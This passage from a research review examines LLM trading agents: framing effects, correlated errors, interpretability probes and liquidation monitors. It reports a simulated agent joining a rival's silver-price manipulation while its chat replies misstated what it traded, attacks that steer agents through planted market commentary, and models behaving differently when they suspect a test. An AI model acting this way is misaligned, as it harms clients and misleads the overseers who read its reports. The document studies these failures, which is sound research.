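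Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by disguising the experiment, for example by replacing shares and dividends with storage permits that earn a fee, and by using unfamiliar numbers. The behavior should fade if the model was recalling published results, and persist if it reflects a general habit. Assigning purchase prices at random while holding the market history constant would isolate the disposition effect. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text about these experiments, but this would be expensive.

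### Copies of one model and real markets

Twenty copies of a model are a poor stand-in for 20 independent traders, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each of n agents makes a valuation error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If 20 agents each make errors with a standard deviation of 5, their average error has a standard deviation of 1.1 when the errors are independent and 4.5 when the correlation between them is 0.8. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models could destabilize real markets through such correlated errors. The danger depends on how much of the trading these agents do and whether others trade against them. A simulation with only copies of the same model, no borrowing and no outside traders can't measure either factor.

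Even if copies of a model trade calmly with each other, a market that mixes that model with others may still form bubbles. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading among their own copies. Some bubbles appeared after 25 fairly quiet periods.

In markets with only its own copies, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, it started at 60 but soon began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen. GPT-5 Mini also followed the trend, but more cautiously, and bubbles took longer to form in its markets. Both models had instructions to maximize their earnings, which may explain why they changed strategy and Lopez-Lira's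 agents didn't.

Mixing models can also help. In some of Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, mispricing was between the levels each model produced alone, but in others it was about as bad as with the worse model alone. A firm that tests an agent only against copies of that agent would miss both effects.

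## Experiments that change the wording of a trading task

Ouyang and Sui changed prices in their simulated markets by telling agents how to reason. The wording of the news an agent reads can also vary while its instructions stay the same. Someone summarizing the news might write that a fund made money in seven of the last ten years, or that it lost money in three of them. A reliable agent should buy the same amount either way.

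### What counts as a framing test

A strict framing test changes only the description, as in the two summaries of the fund, and keeps the available trades, payoffs, probabilities, agent's instructions and source of the message the same. The tester also has to run each version several times to measure random variation. Suppose an agent puts 40% of a portfolio in the fund after one summary and 30% after the other. If repeats of the same summary differ by only one or two percentage points, the wording caused most of the gap.

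Many experiments that look like framing tests change more than the wording. A message that the trading desk has just lost $4 million gives the agent new information. A promised bonus changes the incentives, and a manager's request carries more authority than a rival's. Any of these could be a good reason to trade differently, so a change in the agent's trades wouldn't show that it is unreliable.

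### What prospect theory predicts

Most framing experiments start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as the price they paid, rather than by their total wealth. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, cite standard estimates that give these values for a gain or loss of x dollars:

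value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The 2.25 represents loss aversion. A person with these values would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win about $251. The exponent of 0.88 means each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the one before.

Framing works by moving the reference point. The classic example concerns a disease that threatens 600 people, and *CogBias* (2026) summarizes its two wordings as "200 saved" and "400 die". A version with money could offer a trader who has $600 at stake a choice between keeping $200 for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of keeping everything. As gains, the certain $200 has a value of 106 and the gamble 93, so the trader takes the certain option. The same choice can also be described as losing $400 for certain or taking a two-in-three chance of losing all $600. Now the certain loss has a value of −439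 and the gamble −418, so the trader gambles. (These figures leave out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.)

The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 does not affect the second choice, because it multiplies both options equally. A model could therefore be sensitive to framing without being loss averse.

### The same odds in two wordings

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios they had written, 60 about finance and the rest about health, careers or education, and legal disputes. Each scenario asked whether someone should take an action, such as making an investment, and the model had to answer yes, no or uncertain. One version of the scenario gave the chance of success (say, 60%) and another gave the chance of not succeeding (40%).

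The answer changed in 32.4% of the pairs, but only 0.63% switched between yes and no. Most changes went from uncertain to no, or from yes to uncertain, when the prompt gave the chance of failure. Changes to or from uncertain still matter for a trading agent, because an agent that buys after reading one version and waits after reading the other ends up with a different portfolio.

All seven models changed their answers when the wording changed, from 21.6% of pairs for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 did so in 33.4%. To check that this wasn't just random variation, Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test with three models and more conversational prompts. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between identical wordings and 34.3% of comparisons between opposite wordings.

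In the three-model test, stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out the other probability themselves and base their answer on the odds reduced it only to 22.8%. A developer may therefore do better to have software write out both probabilities than to ask the model to ignore the wording.

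The scenarios generally didn't include enough information to determine a correct answer, so these results measure consistency rather than the quality of the advice.

### A silver trader asked to collude

Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, tested the effect of wording in a much longer task, in which a UBS trader repeatedly asks the agent to help manipulate the silver price. The agent is Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which plays Deutsche Bank's silver trader and is instructed to serve clients, manage risk and maximize profit. The simulation draws on a US lawsuit over silver price fixing, whose complaint quotes chats between bank traders.

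Each run, or episode, contains 46 dated chats and five trading days, with real silver prices from 2011. Every 15 minutes the agent receives a market update, then gives its reasoning and an action. It can also reply to UBS. Its trades move the simulated price.

The agent can also see its clients' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale if the price falls to a set level or a purchase if it rises to one. In one update, silver was at $28.44 and a client had an order to sell 300,000 ounces at $28.24. If the two banks pushed the price down 20 cents, they would trigger that sale. The client would sell at a bad price, and the banks could hope to buy silver back for less.

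UBS made six such requests per episode. Margolin counted the agent as going along if it traded in the direction UBS wanted. The main experiment used 50 of the study's 260 episodes, ten for each wording:

| Wording | Added to the first request | Traded along | Agreed in its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing | 5% | 2% |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 25% | 33% |
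| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 10% | 0% |
| Blame | a loss, and the agent is the one who has to prevent it | 33% | 12% |
| Credit | a gain, and the agent's trade makes it happen | 18% | 8% |

The differences from neutral wording were statistically significant for loss, blame and credit, but not for gain. The result for credit was barely significant (p = 0.046) and would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons. Clients' losses from triggered orders totalled $0.76 million over the ten neutral episodes and $2.81 million over the ten with blame.

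Comparing the loss and gain requests is a fairer test of framing than using the neutral requests as a baseline, because the neutral requests give the agent no reason to help. When Margolin grouped loss with blame and gain with credit, the loss wordings raised participation by 15 percentage points (p = 0.001). Making the agent personally responsible added about 8 points, which could be due to chance.

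Even this comparison isn't fully strict, because a loss if the price stays up and a gain if it falls are separate claims, and each could be true or false. In one update that Margolin reproduces, the agent held no silver and had made no profit or loss that day. A high price couldn't have put it "underwater", so UBS's message was false as well as negative. An agent that checked the message against its own position would have had no reason to act on it.

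Loss wording seems to have the opposite effect in Zhang and colleagues' test, where it made models less likely to recommend acting. This is probably because the bad outcome in that test came from acting, whereas the loss in UBS's test came from not acting. In both tests, the models moved away from the option that the prompt linked to a loss.

### What the agent wrote and what it traded

The agent's replies to UBS were a poor guide to its trades. It made the requested trade in 55 of 300 cases, but agreed in words in only two of those. In another 31 cases, it agreed but didn't make the trade. A compliance officer who read only the chat would have missed nearly all the trades and investigated many that never happened.

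The agent agreed without trading most often under loss wording. Under blame wording, it made 20 trades, none with a message of agreement. On days when it could talk but not trade, it agreed with 80% of UBS's proposals under loss wording, 69% under blame wording and 20% under neutral wording. Margolin added these measures after the runs, but the graders saw only the neutral version of each request, so they didn't know which wording the agent had received.

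The mismatch also makes the trading score harder to interpret, because an agent that sells as the price falls may be following the trend rather than helping UBS. Trend-following can't easily explain why the score varied with the wording, though, since every episode used the same underlying prices. Some agents also stated their intent. After a request worded in terms of losses, one wrote that it would sell to push the price towards a client's stop-loss order and benefit UBS.

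### Pressure from managers and a second bank

Margolin also varied a memo from the agent's managers. One version reported a $4 million loss and warned that a second loss could close the desk, while another reported a $4 million profit and a possible expansion. Two more versions blamed the agent for the loss or credited it with the profit. UBS's wording stayed neutral.

Before the first chat of the day, the agent traded an average of 18,000 ounces after a neutral memo and between 180,600 and 349,000 ounces after the other memos, or 10 to 19 times as much. It went along with UBS in 3% of requests after the neutral memo and in 0% to 17% after the others, which is not a clear effect with five episodes per version.

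The memos changed the reported results and what was at stake, so the increase in volume isn't a framing effect. The agent may also have inferred from the memos how large its trades should be. A desk that makes or loses $4 million must take big positions, since holding 18,000 ounces earns only $18,000 when silver rises by a dollar. Reporting the same $4 million result in every memo and varying only the description would separate the effect of wording from the effect of information.

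In another experiment, a second bank supported each of UBS's requests in the same style. Participation rose from 18% to 40% with credit wording and hardly changed with neutral, loss or gain wording. It rose from 33% to 48% with blame wording, but that increase wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also changed the situation, since the agent now had two banks on one side of the trade.

### How far the silver result reaches

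Margolin estimates that ten episodes per wording are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more between two wordings. The baseline was also uncertain. In a later experiment, a nearly identical neutral condition gave 12% instead of 5%. Using 12% as the baseline would cut the apparent effect of loss wording from 20 points to 13.

Agents rarely went along with any request after the first two of the six. With the four non-neutral wordings, they went along 48 times out of 80 on the first two requests and four times out of 160 on the rest. The requests always came in the same order, so the wording may have lost its effect over time, or the later requests may have been less tempting. Shuffling the order would help to show which.

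Margolin used a version of Gemma compressed to four bits per number, which can reduce a model's accuracy. A second small model, Ministral 3 14B, showed no clear effect. It complied with 27% of requests with neutral wording, 23% with loss wording and 33% with blame. But Ministral had only five episodes per wording, and all the neutral requests it complied with came from two episodes, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment shows that wording can change one small model's trades, but its rates can't be used to predict how often the much larger models that brokers offered in late 2026 would comply.

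### Choices with stated payoffs

Marks and Vollberg found almost no loss aversion when models could see exactly what they might win or lose. In one task, nine models chose between a guaranteed amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble in at least 94% of cases where it had the higher expected value, and in no more than 10% of cases where it had the lower. Older models did worse, with GPT-4o-mini taking the gamble in 54% of cases where it had the lower expected value.

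GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also did a stock-trading version with percentage gains and losses. In most conditions, they chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time. In the one condition where choices varied enough to estimate loss aversion, Kimi gave losses 1.007 times the weight of gains, compared with 2.25 in the standard estimate for people.

When Marks and Vollberg asked the same models how each outcome would feel, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains the highest possible rating but placed large losses only about halfway between neutral and the lowest rating. The models' choices showed little of this asymmetry, so asking a model how it feels about losing money is a poor way to predict its trades.

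These tasks changed the amounts of money instead of describing the same outcome in different words, so they test a possible cause of framing effects but not framing itself. Their results don't directly contradict Margolin's.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) reworded an auction task without changing its payoffs. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Bidding lower doesn't reduce the price a winner pays and may lose a profitable purchase. The four models tested included Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of Margolin's model.

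| Description of the payoffs | Average distance from the best bid |
|---|---|
| Standard | $3.13 |
| As gains only | $3.06 |
| As losses from a starting sum | $3.73 |
| As gains and losses to weigh up | $3.68 |
| As deductions from money the bidder already has | $4.00 |
| By comparing buying and selling prices | $2.46 |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. Models bid lower on average when given the loss description, but some bid higher. With only four models, the test can't rule out a modest effect.

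Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to be risk-averse, the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71. The models were following a new instruction, so this isn't a framing effect. The instruction was a poor one because the best bid in this task doesn't depend on attitude to risk. Explaining what happens after a winning or losing bid cut the error to $1.29.

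### Do explicit payoffs explain the difference?

Wording may matter less when the prompt states the consequences of each option, because the model can then calculate the answer. UBS did not state how much the agent would gain or lose, and wording had a large effect. Marks and Vollberg stated every payoff and found near-optimal choices. Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct support, because they used the same scenarios and models and nearly eliminated the effect of wording by stating both probabilities.

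Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a large effect that also fits this explanation, in a task without money. They asked 82 models to vote for A or B in a situation where people who choose B die unless enough others choose it too. Models chose B 4.3% of the time in one wording and 68.8% in the other. The first wording states that anyone who chooses A will survive, while the second leaves the model to infer it. Much of the effect could come from this difference, although Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent. The wordings also differ slightly in what happens if the vote is exactly tied.

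Other evidence suggests that explicit payoffs are not the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also had models rank schools in a task where honest ranking is always best, and most of their gain and loss descriptions made the rankings less accurate. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open cards with extra information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, but this didn't remove the framing effect in most of them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the added information that helped was the half of the odds that the wording had left out.

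The choice of models could also explain part of the difference. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* cites a study that found gain and loss wording had little effect on reasoning models. Marks and Vollberg's older models made the worst choices. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before answering, and each changed about a third of its answers in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Margolin's task also differs from the others in involving an improper request, a persuasive counterparty and a long conversation. A researcher could isolate the role of payoffs by rerunning the silver simulation and adding one line to each request that states the agent's position and what it would gain or lose if the price moved by ten cents. If the gap between loss and gain wording then disappeared in Gemma, explicit payoffs would be the best explanation.

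### Asset choice and position size

Few experiments have tested how wording a task in terms of gains or losses affects which asset an agent buys or how much of it. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* changed only the company's name in a news item, but a name also gives information about the company, so the test measures preference rather than framing. The list displayed to agents in DXRG changed which assets they bought by changing which ones they saw.

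*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) directly measured the weights a model assigned when building portfolios for 324 investor profiles. Bitcoin's average weight was 8.47%, with a median of 5%. The profiles described customers with different goals, so their weights should differ. The study's main experiment changed the model's internal activity rather than the prompt.

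An experiment outside finance suggests that wording could change a trading agent's position sizes even when it doesn't change the agent's choice of asset. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. In one scenario, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials, regardless of wording. But wording the options as losses lowered the probability it gave the risky option by 14.2 percentage points when the certain option came first and by 7.1 points when it came second. Prospect theory predicts an increase. A trading agent that set its position sizes from such probabilities would buy different amounts under the two wordings, and a test that recorded only its choice of asset would not detect the difference.

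The two summaries of the fund would make a simple test of whether wording affects portfolio weights. The tester would ask the model what percentage to invest, swap the summaries between two otherwise similar funds, and repeat each version often enough to measure random variation. A third version with both the winning and losing years would show whether Zhang and colleagues' remedy also works for position sizes.

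### The same market data presented differently

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested whether a company could mislead a rival's agent by changing how market data looks. Their agents set product prices rather than trading securities. In each simulated market, two or three firms chose prices for 300 rounds, and the researchers altered only what one firm's agent read. They changed the number format, reordered the firms in the price history, or added a sentence such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand."

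They measured the result with an index of the firms' average profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means that firms earn what they would under normal competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as if they set prices together. A negative index means that they earn less than under normal competition. The results for three commercial models in two-firm markets were:

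| Change to the data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Prices written as words | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Firms listed from lowest to highest price | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| "Stagnating" sentence added | −1.95 | −1.88 | −0.41 |
| Sentence added, then deleted by software | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The last row helps show how much the index varies by chance. Deleting the sentence left GPT-4o with almost the original prompt, yet its index was 0.08 instead of 0.61. Reordering the firms lowered the index only slightly more, so that drop may be mostly noise. The index for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, varied even more. With unaltered data, it was −1.19 in the main experiment and 0.79 in a later one, a bigger gap than the average effect of either formatting or ordering on that model.

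The effect of the added sentence is much too large for this explanation. Extra text alone doesn't explain it either, because neutral sentences in the same place had much smaller effects or none in three small open models. When the altered agent changed its price, its rivals moved theirs in the same direction by 65% to 99% as much.

Adding the sentence is the least strict of the three tests of wording because the sentence makes a claim about demand. Lee and Park argue that it carries no information in their simulation, where demand is fixed and the agent already has the figures, but a real trader who read that demand was weakening might be right to react. Writing prices as words and reordering the firms are stricter tests, and their effects were smaller and varied between models. Some of the other number formats also changed the information, for example by rounding prices to one decimal place.

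Someone who supplies a trading agent's data or news could influence its orders without giving it any instructions. Software can put numbers and lists into a standard format before the agent reads them, but removing commentary is harder to justify because some of it is real news.

### Suspicion of being tested

All these results come from artificial tasks, and recent models often suspect that the tasks are artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examined an Anthropic model's behaviour in a security incident and compared it with other models, found that most of them considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services were simulated. Such suspicion could bias a test in either direction. A model that thinks the market is fake may take risks it would avoid with real money. If it thinks someone is testing its ethics, it may refuse a request it would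 otherwise accept.

Evidence is mixed on how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because more obviously dangerous tasks could prompt both suspicion and caution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

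Asking a model whether it is being tested can make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked models in a simulated fraud scenario whether the scenario was a test. GPT-5.2 said yes in seven of ten attempts. However, some models treated the added question itself as a clue in their reasoning, so the answers don't show whether they would have suspected a test without it.

In a framing experiment, if the agent suspects a test equally often with both wordings, its suspicion may change how often it trades without creating a difference between them. Suspicion could create a difference if one wording looks more like a test. A request that blames the agent for a rival bank's losses may seem more contrived than a plain one, and a capable model may recognize a version of the disease problem from its training data. Margolin's agent never mentioned the lawsuit in more than 120,000 replies,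 so it probably didn't recognize the case, but that doesn't show whether it believed the market was real.

A firm can reduce the problem by testing its agent on copies of prompts from its own trading records. The tester would change only one description in each prompt and compare the orders without executing them. These prompts look like the agent's normal work because the rest of their text comes from real prompts.

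## Reading a model's internal activity

The tests described so far measure what a model writes or how it trades. Anyone who has a copy of the model can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Activations might show which facts a decision depended on, or signal a bad order before it reaches the market.

### Activations and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its own adjustment to that list:

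new list = old list + layer's adjustment

After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. In Gemma 2 9B, a small open model Google released in 2024, the list for each token has 3,584 numbers, so a news article of 1,000 tokens produces about 3.6 million numbers at each layer.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from these numbers. To build one, a researcher collects activations from cases with known outcomes, such as positions that did and didn't end in liquidation, and fits a weight to each number:

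score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.1, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred cases perfectly by chance, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on cases it wasn't fitted to. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. In the silver simulation, for example, Margolin found that the wording of UBS's requests still measurably affected the agent's activations on the last trading day, in August, although the agent had almost stopped going along with the requests after January.

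### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property a researcher chose to look for. Reading the numbers in a model's internal activity one at a time doesn't work, because most of them have no single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (one of a network's individual units) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to represent several.

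A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. Researchers leave the language model unchanged, record its activations on a large body of text, and train a second network to rewrite them as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. In the basic version that Shu and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the activations z into feature values h, and a decoder uses those values to rebuild the activations as ẑ:

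h = ReLU(z · W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = h · W_dec + b_dec

W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec hold the numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature values, and α sets its strength.

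Suppose that the model has only two activations, z = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with b_enc and b_dec set to zero:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | 5 |

Only feature C is active. If its decoder weights are also (0.6, 0.8), the decoder multiplies them by 5 and recovers (3, 4) exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An autoencoder that used one feature for the 3 and another for the 4 would also have no reconstruction error, but its loss would be 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Training therefore favours a single feature for activations that often occur together. If this pair of activations occurs mainly in text about interest rates, C becomes an interest-rate feature.

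The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Lowering C from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so training would lower it. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting how many features are active instead of how large they are.

The features come without names, so another language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. Tatsat and Shater (2025), both at the bank Barclays, brought these methods to finance in *Beyond the Black Box*, which they believed was the first such study. In their example, asking for the capital of France activates features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. None of these is needed to answer "Paris", so a list of active features can include associations that have no effect on the answer.

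### A map of economic features

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to study how Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions, makes economic forecasts. Google DeepMind had already trained the autoencoder, which has 131,072 features. Many of them concern subjects such as cooking and sports.

Chen and colleagues started from the labels they wanted instead of labelling every feature. They chose 46 economic topics, such as inflation, leverage and risk aversion, and had a GPT model write short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each. They then recorded how strongly each feature responded to each topic's phrases and scored every pairing:

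score = average activation on the topic × topic's share of the feature's above-average activation

Suppose there are only three topics, and a feature's average activation is 6 on inflation phrases, 3 on monetary policy phrases and 0 on dividend phrases. Only inflation is above the feature's overall average of 3, so its share is 1 and its score is 6 × 1 = 6. The other two topics score zero, so the feature joins the inflation group. Chen and colleagues dropped features that responded to more than about ten topics, then dropped the weakest of the rest. This left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the total.

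To check the labels, Chen and colleagues artificially raised the activity of each topic's features and asked the model to name three financial concepts. The answers matched the topics, with words such as "option" and "call" for derivatives. This shows that the features affect the right vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that they represent the economic idea in the label, because the researchers had selected them for responding to that vocabulary.

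They also compared the model's forecasts of 14 economic variables with surveys of forecasters and investors. The correlations were broadly in line with those in an earlier study for every variable except the interest rate on three-month US government debt. This comparison tests whether the model makes sensible forecasts, but it doesn't test the labels.

### Different questions about the same news

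The model received the same *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 for each forecast, and only the name of the variable in the prompt changed. One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a client for its exchange-traded fund services and was cutting about 200 jobs. When the variable was the S&P 500, passive investing was the topic that stood out most, with 12% of the extra activation. When it was employment, human resources stood out most, with 15%.

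These percentages cover only what was unusual about the model's activity on each question. Chen and colleagues first subtracted the activation typical for that forecast, then the article's average across all 14 questions. The percentages would show a contrast even if the model's activity was nearly the same for both questions.

Since an active feature may have no effect on the answer, Chen and colleagues also estimated each feature's contribution. The model had to answer with one letter, for an increase, a decrease or uncertainty. They summarized its leaning as:

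leaning = log(probability of "increase" / probability of "decrease")

They then worked backwards through the later layers to calculate a gradient for each feature at each token, which is how much the leaning changes per unit of activation. A feature's contribution to the answer is:

contribution = sum over all tokens of (activation × gradient)

If a feature has an activation of 4 at one token and a gradient of 0.05, it contributes 0.2. That would move even odds to about 55 to 45 in favour of an increase. A feature with a higher activation of 10 but a gradient of zero contributes nothing.

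Chen and colleagues averaged the contributions by month and topic, ignored whether they pointed up or down, and grouped the topics into five themes. The largest theme changed with the forecast:

| Forecast | Largest theme | Share of all five themes | Main topics within the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds | Financial markets | 31% | Fixed income (60%) |
| Consumer spending | The wider economy | 34% | GDP (48%), quantitative easing (24%) |
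| Business investment | Corporate finance | 61% | Investments (48%), capital spending (21%) |

The pattern is sensible, and the change in the question must have caused it, since the news was the same. The exact shares are less reliable because they leave out the 94% of features without an economic label and anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The labels may also be too narrow. For example, features labeled "quantitative easing" (large-scale bond buying by a central bank) may respond to economic stimulus in general, since the US Federal Reserve began quantitative easing only in late 2008.

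The contributions are also approximations. Each one estimates the effect of removing a feature by multiplying the feature's activation by a gradient, which only describes the effect of a small change. Switching off each topic's features and rerunning the forecast would show how good the estimates are.

### The model's own explanations

Researchers often ask a model to explain its forecast and treat the answer as its reasoning. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose the topics relevant to each forecast from the list of 46 and give them weights adding up to 100. For each economic variable, they then correlated the model's average weights with the average size of the measured contributions.

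The two accounts agreed substantially for some forecasts. The correlation wasn't statistically significant for four variables: state and local government spending, housing investment, the three-month government rate and the corporate bond rate. With 46 topics, any correlation below about 0.29 would fail a standard significance test, so the accounts could still agree moderately on those four. Chen and colleagues describe a "stark disconnect" in their abstract, but in their discussion of the results they call the agreement partial and even remarkable.

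Another problem with the comparison is that the two accounts come from different tasks. The contributions describe how the model chose a single letter, whereas the explanation came from a prompt that listed topics and asked for weights along with a forecast. The model may have processed the news differently each time. A better test would compare how well each account predicts the change in the forecast when a topic is removed from the article. For example, if the explanation gives job cuts a weight of 40 and the contributions put them near zero, deleting the job cuts should change the forecast only if the explanation is right.

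Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it made its forecast. The mismatch may be larger or smaller in newer models.

### Features as inputs to a trading strategy

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the features could predict stock returns. They ran company news alerts from Reuters through the same model and trained a conventional classifier on four years of features at a time to predict whether each stock would rise or fall. A portfolio that bought the 20% of stocks with the best predictions and bet against the 20% with the worst had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 when the classifier used the model's ordinary activations. The classifier predicted the direction of returns correctly 51.45% of the time with the features and 50.90% with the ordinary activations.

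The features may not account for all of this improvement. The ordinary activations came from the model's last layer, but the feature map uses layer 20, and the middle of the model may contain more useful information. Comparing the features with layer 20's own activations would show how much of the improvement comes from the features themselves.

A smaller set of 50 features scored 3.84, slightly above the ordinary activations, but Chen and colleagues chose the 50 using results from all the training periods together, so information from later years leaked into the choice for early ones. The alerts also come from 2015 to 2024, so look-ahead bias is possible. A strategy that opens and closes its whole portfolio every day would also incur heavy trading costs.

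### An early warning of liquidation

For a firm that runs trading agents, the most valuable use of activations would be to catch dangerous orders. Ordinary data, such as an asset's volatility and the agent's settings, already gives some warning, so an activation monitor is only worth having if it gives better warning in new cases, before the agent's decision takes effect.

Barton and colleagues tried to predict which DXAP positions would end in liquidation. They wrote down the question and method in advance. Their baseline used 25 ordinary variables, and they tested whether it improved when they added activations from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that read the same document as the trading agent. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged positions that ended in liquidation, averaged over strict and loose cutoffs. Flagging positions at random would score 0.032,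 since 205 of the 6,390 positions ended in liquidation.

The ordinary variables scored 0.1145, and adding the activations raised the score by 0.0150 (90% confidence interval 0.0013 to 0.0312). Adding word counts from the same documents lowered the score slightly, so the gain from the activations didn't come simply from which words appeared.

The gain appeared only when the small model had read the agent's order. Barton and colleagues took activations at four points in the document, and those from the three points before the order each slightly lowered the score. The activations from after the order revealed the asset and the direction of the trade almost perfectly, so the small model may have been responding mainly to the order. Even the improvement from just before the order to just after it could be due to chance.

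This rules out a warning before the agent decides, but a check between the order and its execution could still prevent a loss. If the software flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, the version with activations would catch 71 of the 205 liquidations, while the version with ordinary variables would catch 57. About 570 of the roughly 640 orders flagged using activations would be false alarms.

A much simpler rule does better on the same records. Flagging every order from momentum agents with the highest trading frequency setting would have caught 128 liquidations with only slightly more flags, since these agents held about 11% of the positions. This rule comes from the same data used to test it, so it would probably do worse on new data. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the 25 variables were a weak baseline.

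Barton and colleagues also tested whether activations could help predict which way prices would move. Across 689 recorded decisions, adding activations to ordinary data improved predictions no more than chance would.

### Less varied plans before losses

To look for warning signs in TradeArena's records, Xue combined the agent's reasons, risk notes and target weights for each decision into one text and turned it into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole text. Xue then compared the four decisions before each of 80 loss points, taken from eight runs, with decisions from normal periods.

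The main measure was effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions a group of embeddings varies in. It should be high if an agent's plans range over interest rates, company news and momentum, and low if they are all variations on one theme. Effective rank was lower before 97.5% of the loss points with one embedding method and before 85% with another. The agents' vocabulary stayed about as varied as before, so they weren't simply repeating words. Xue interprets this as a sign that the agents' reasoning narrowed before failure.

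This signal comes from text the agents wrote and mostly disappears without it. When Xue had three models return only target weights, GPT-5.5's weights narrowed before losses, Claude Opus 4.7's narrowed slightly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not.

The calculation itself may produce some of the narrowing. A group of four decisions can look less varied than a larger group just because it is small, so the comparison also needs groups of four from calm periods. Xue reports that the effective rank fell by 280 for GPT-5.5 in a check with another embedding model. But each run had only 52 decisions, and 52 points can't vary in more than 51 independent directions, so it isn't clear what that figure measures.

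A test with random noise raises the same doubt. Xue added market returns to the embeddings of three models' plans, and narrowing appeared before 53% of the loss points. When Xue added random noise to the prices, narrowing appeared before 93% to 100% of them. Noise should weaken a real signal or leave it unchanged, but Xue counts this result as evidence that the signal is robust.

Xue's results also don't show whether the embeddings predict losses better than market data alone. Prices often become more volatile before a large loss, and agents all writing about the same falling market will produce similar plans. The results don't show how often the plans became more similar without a loss following, which would determine how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

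### Reading a different model from the one that traded

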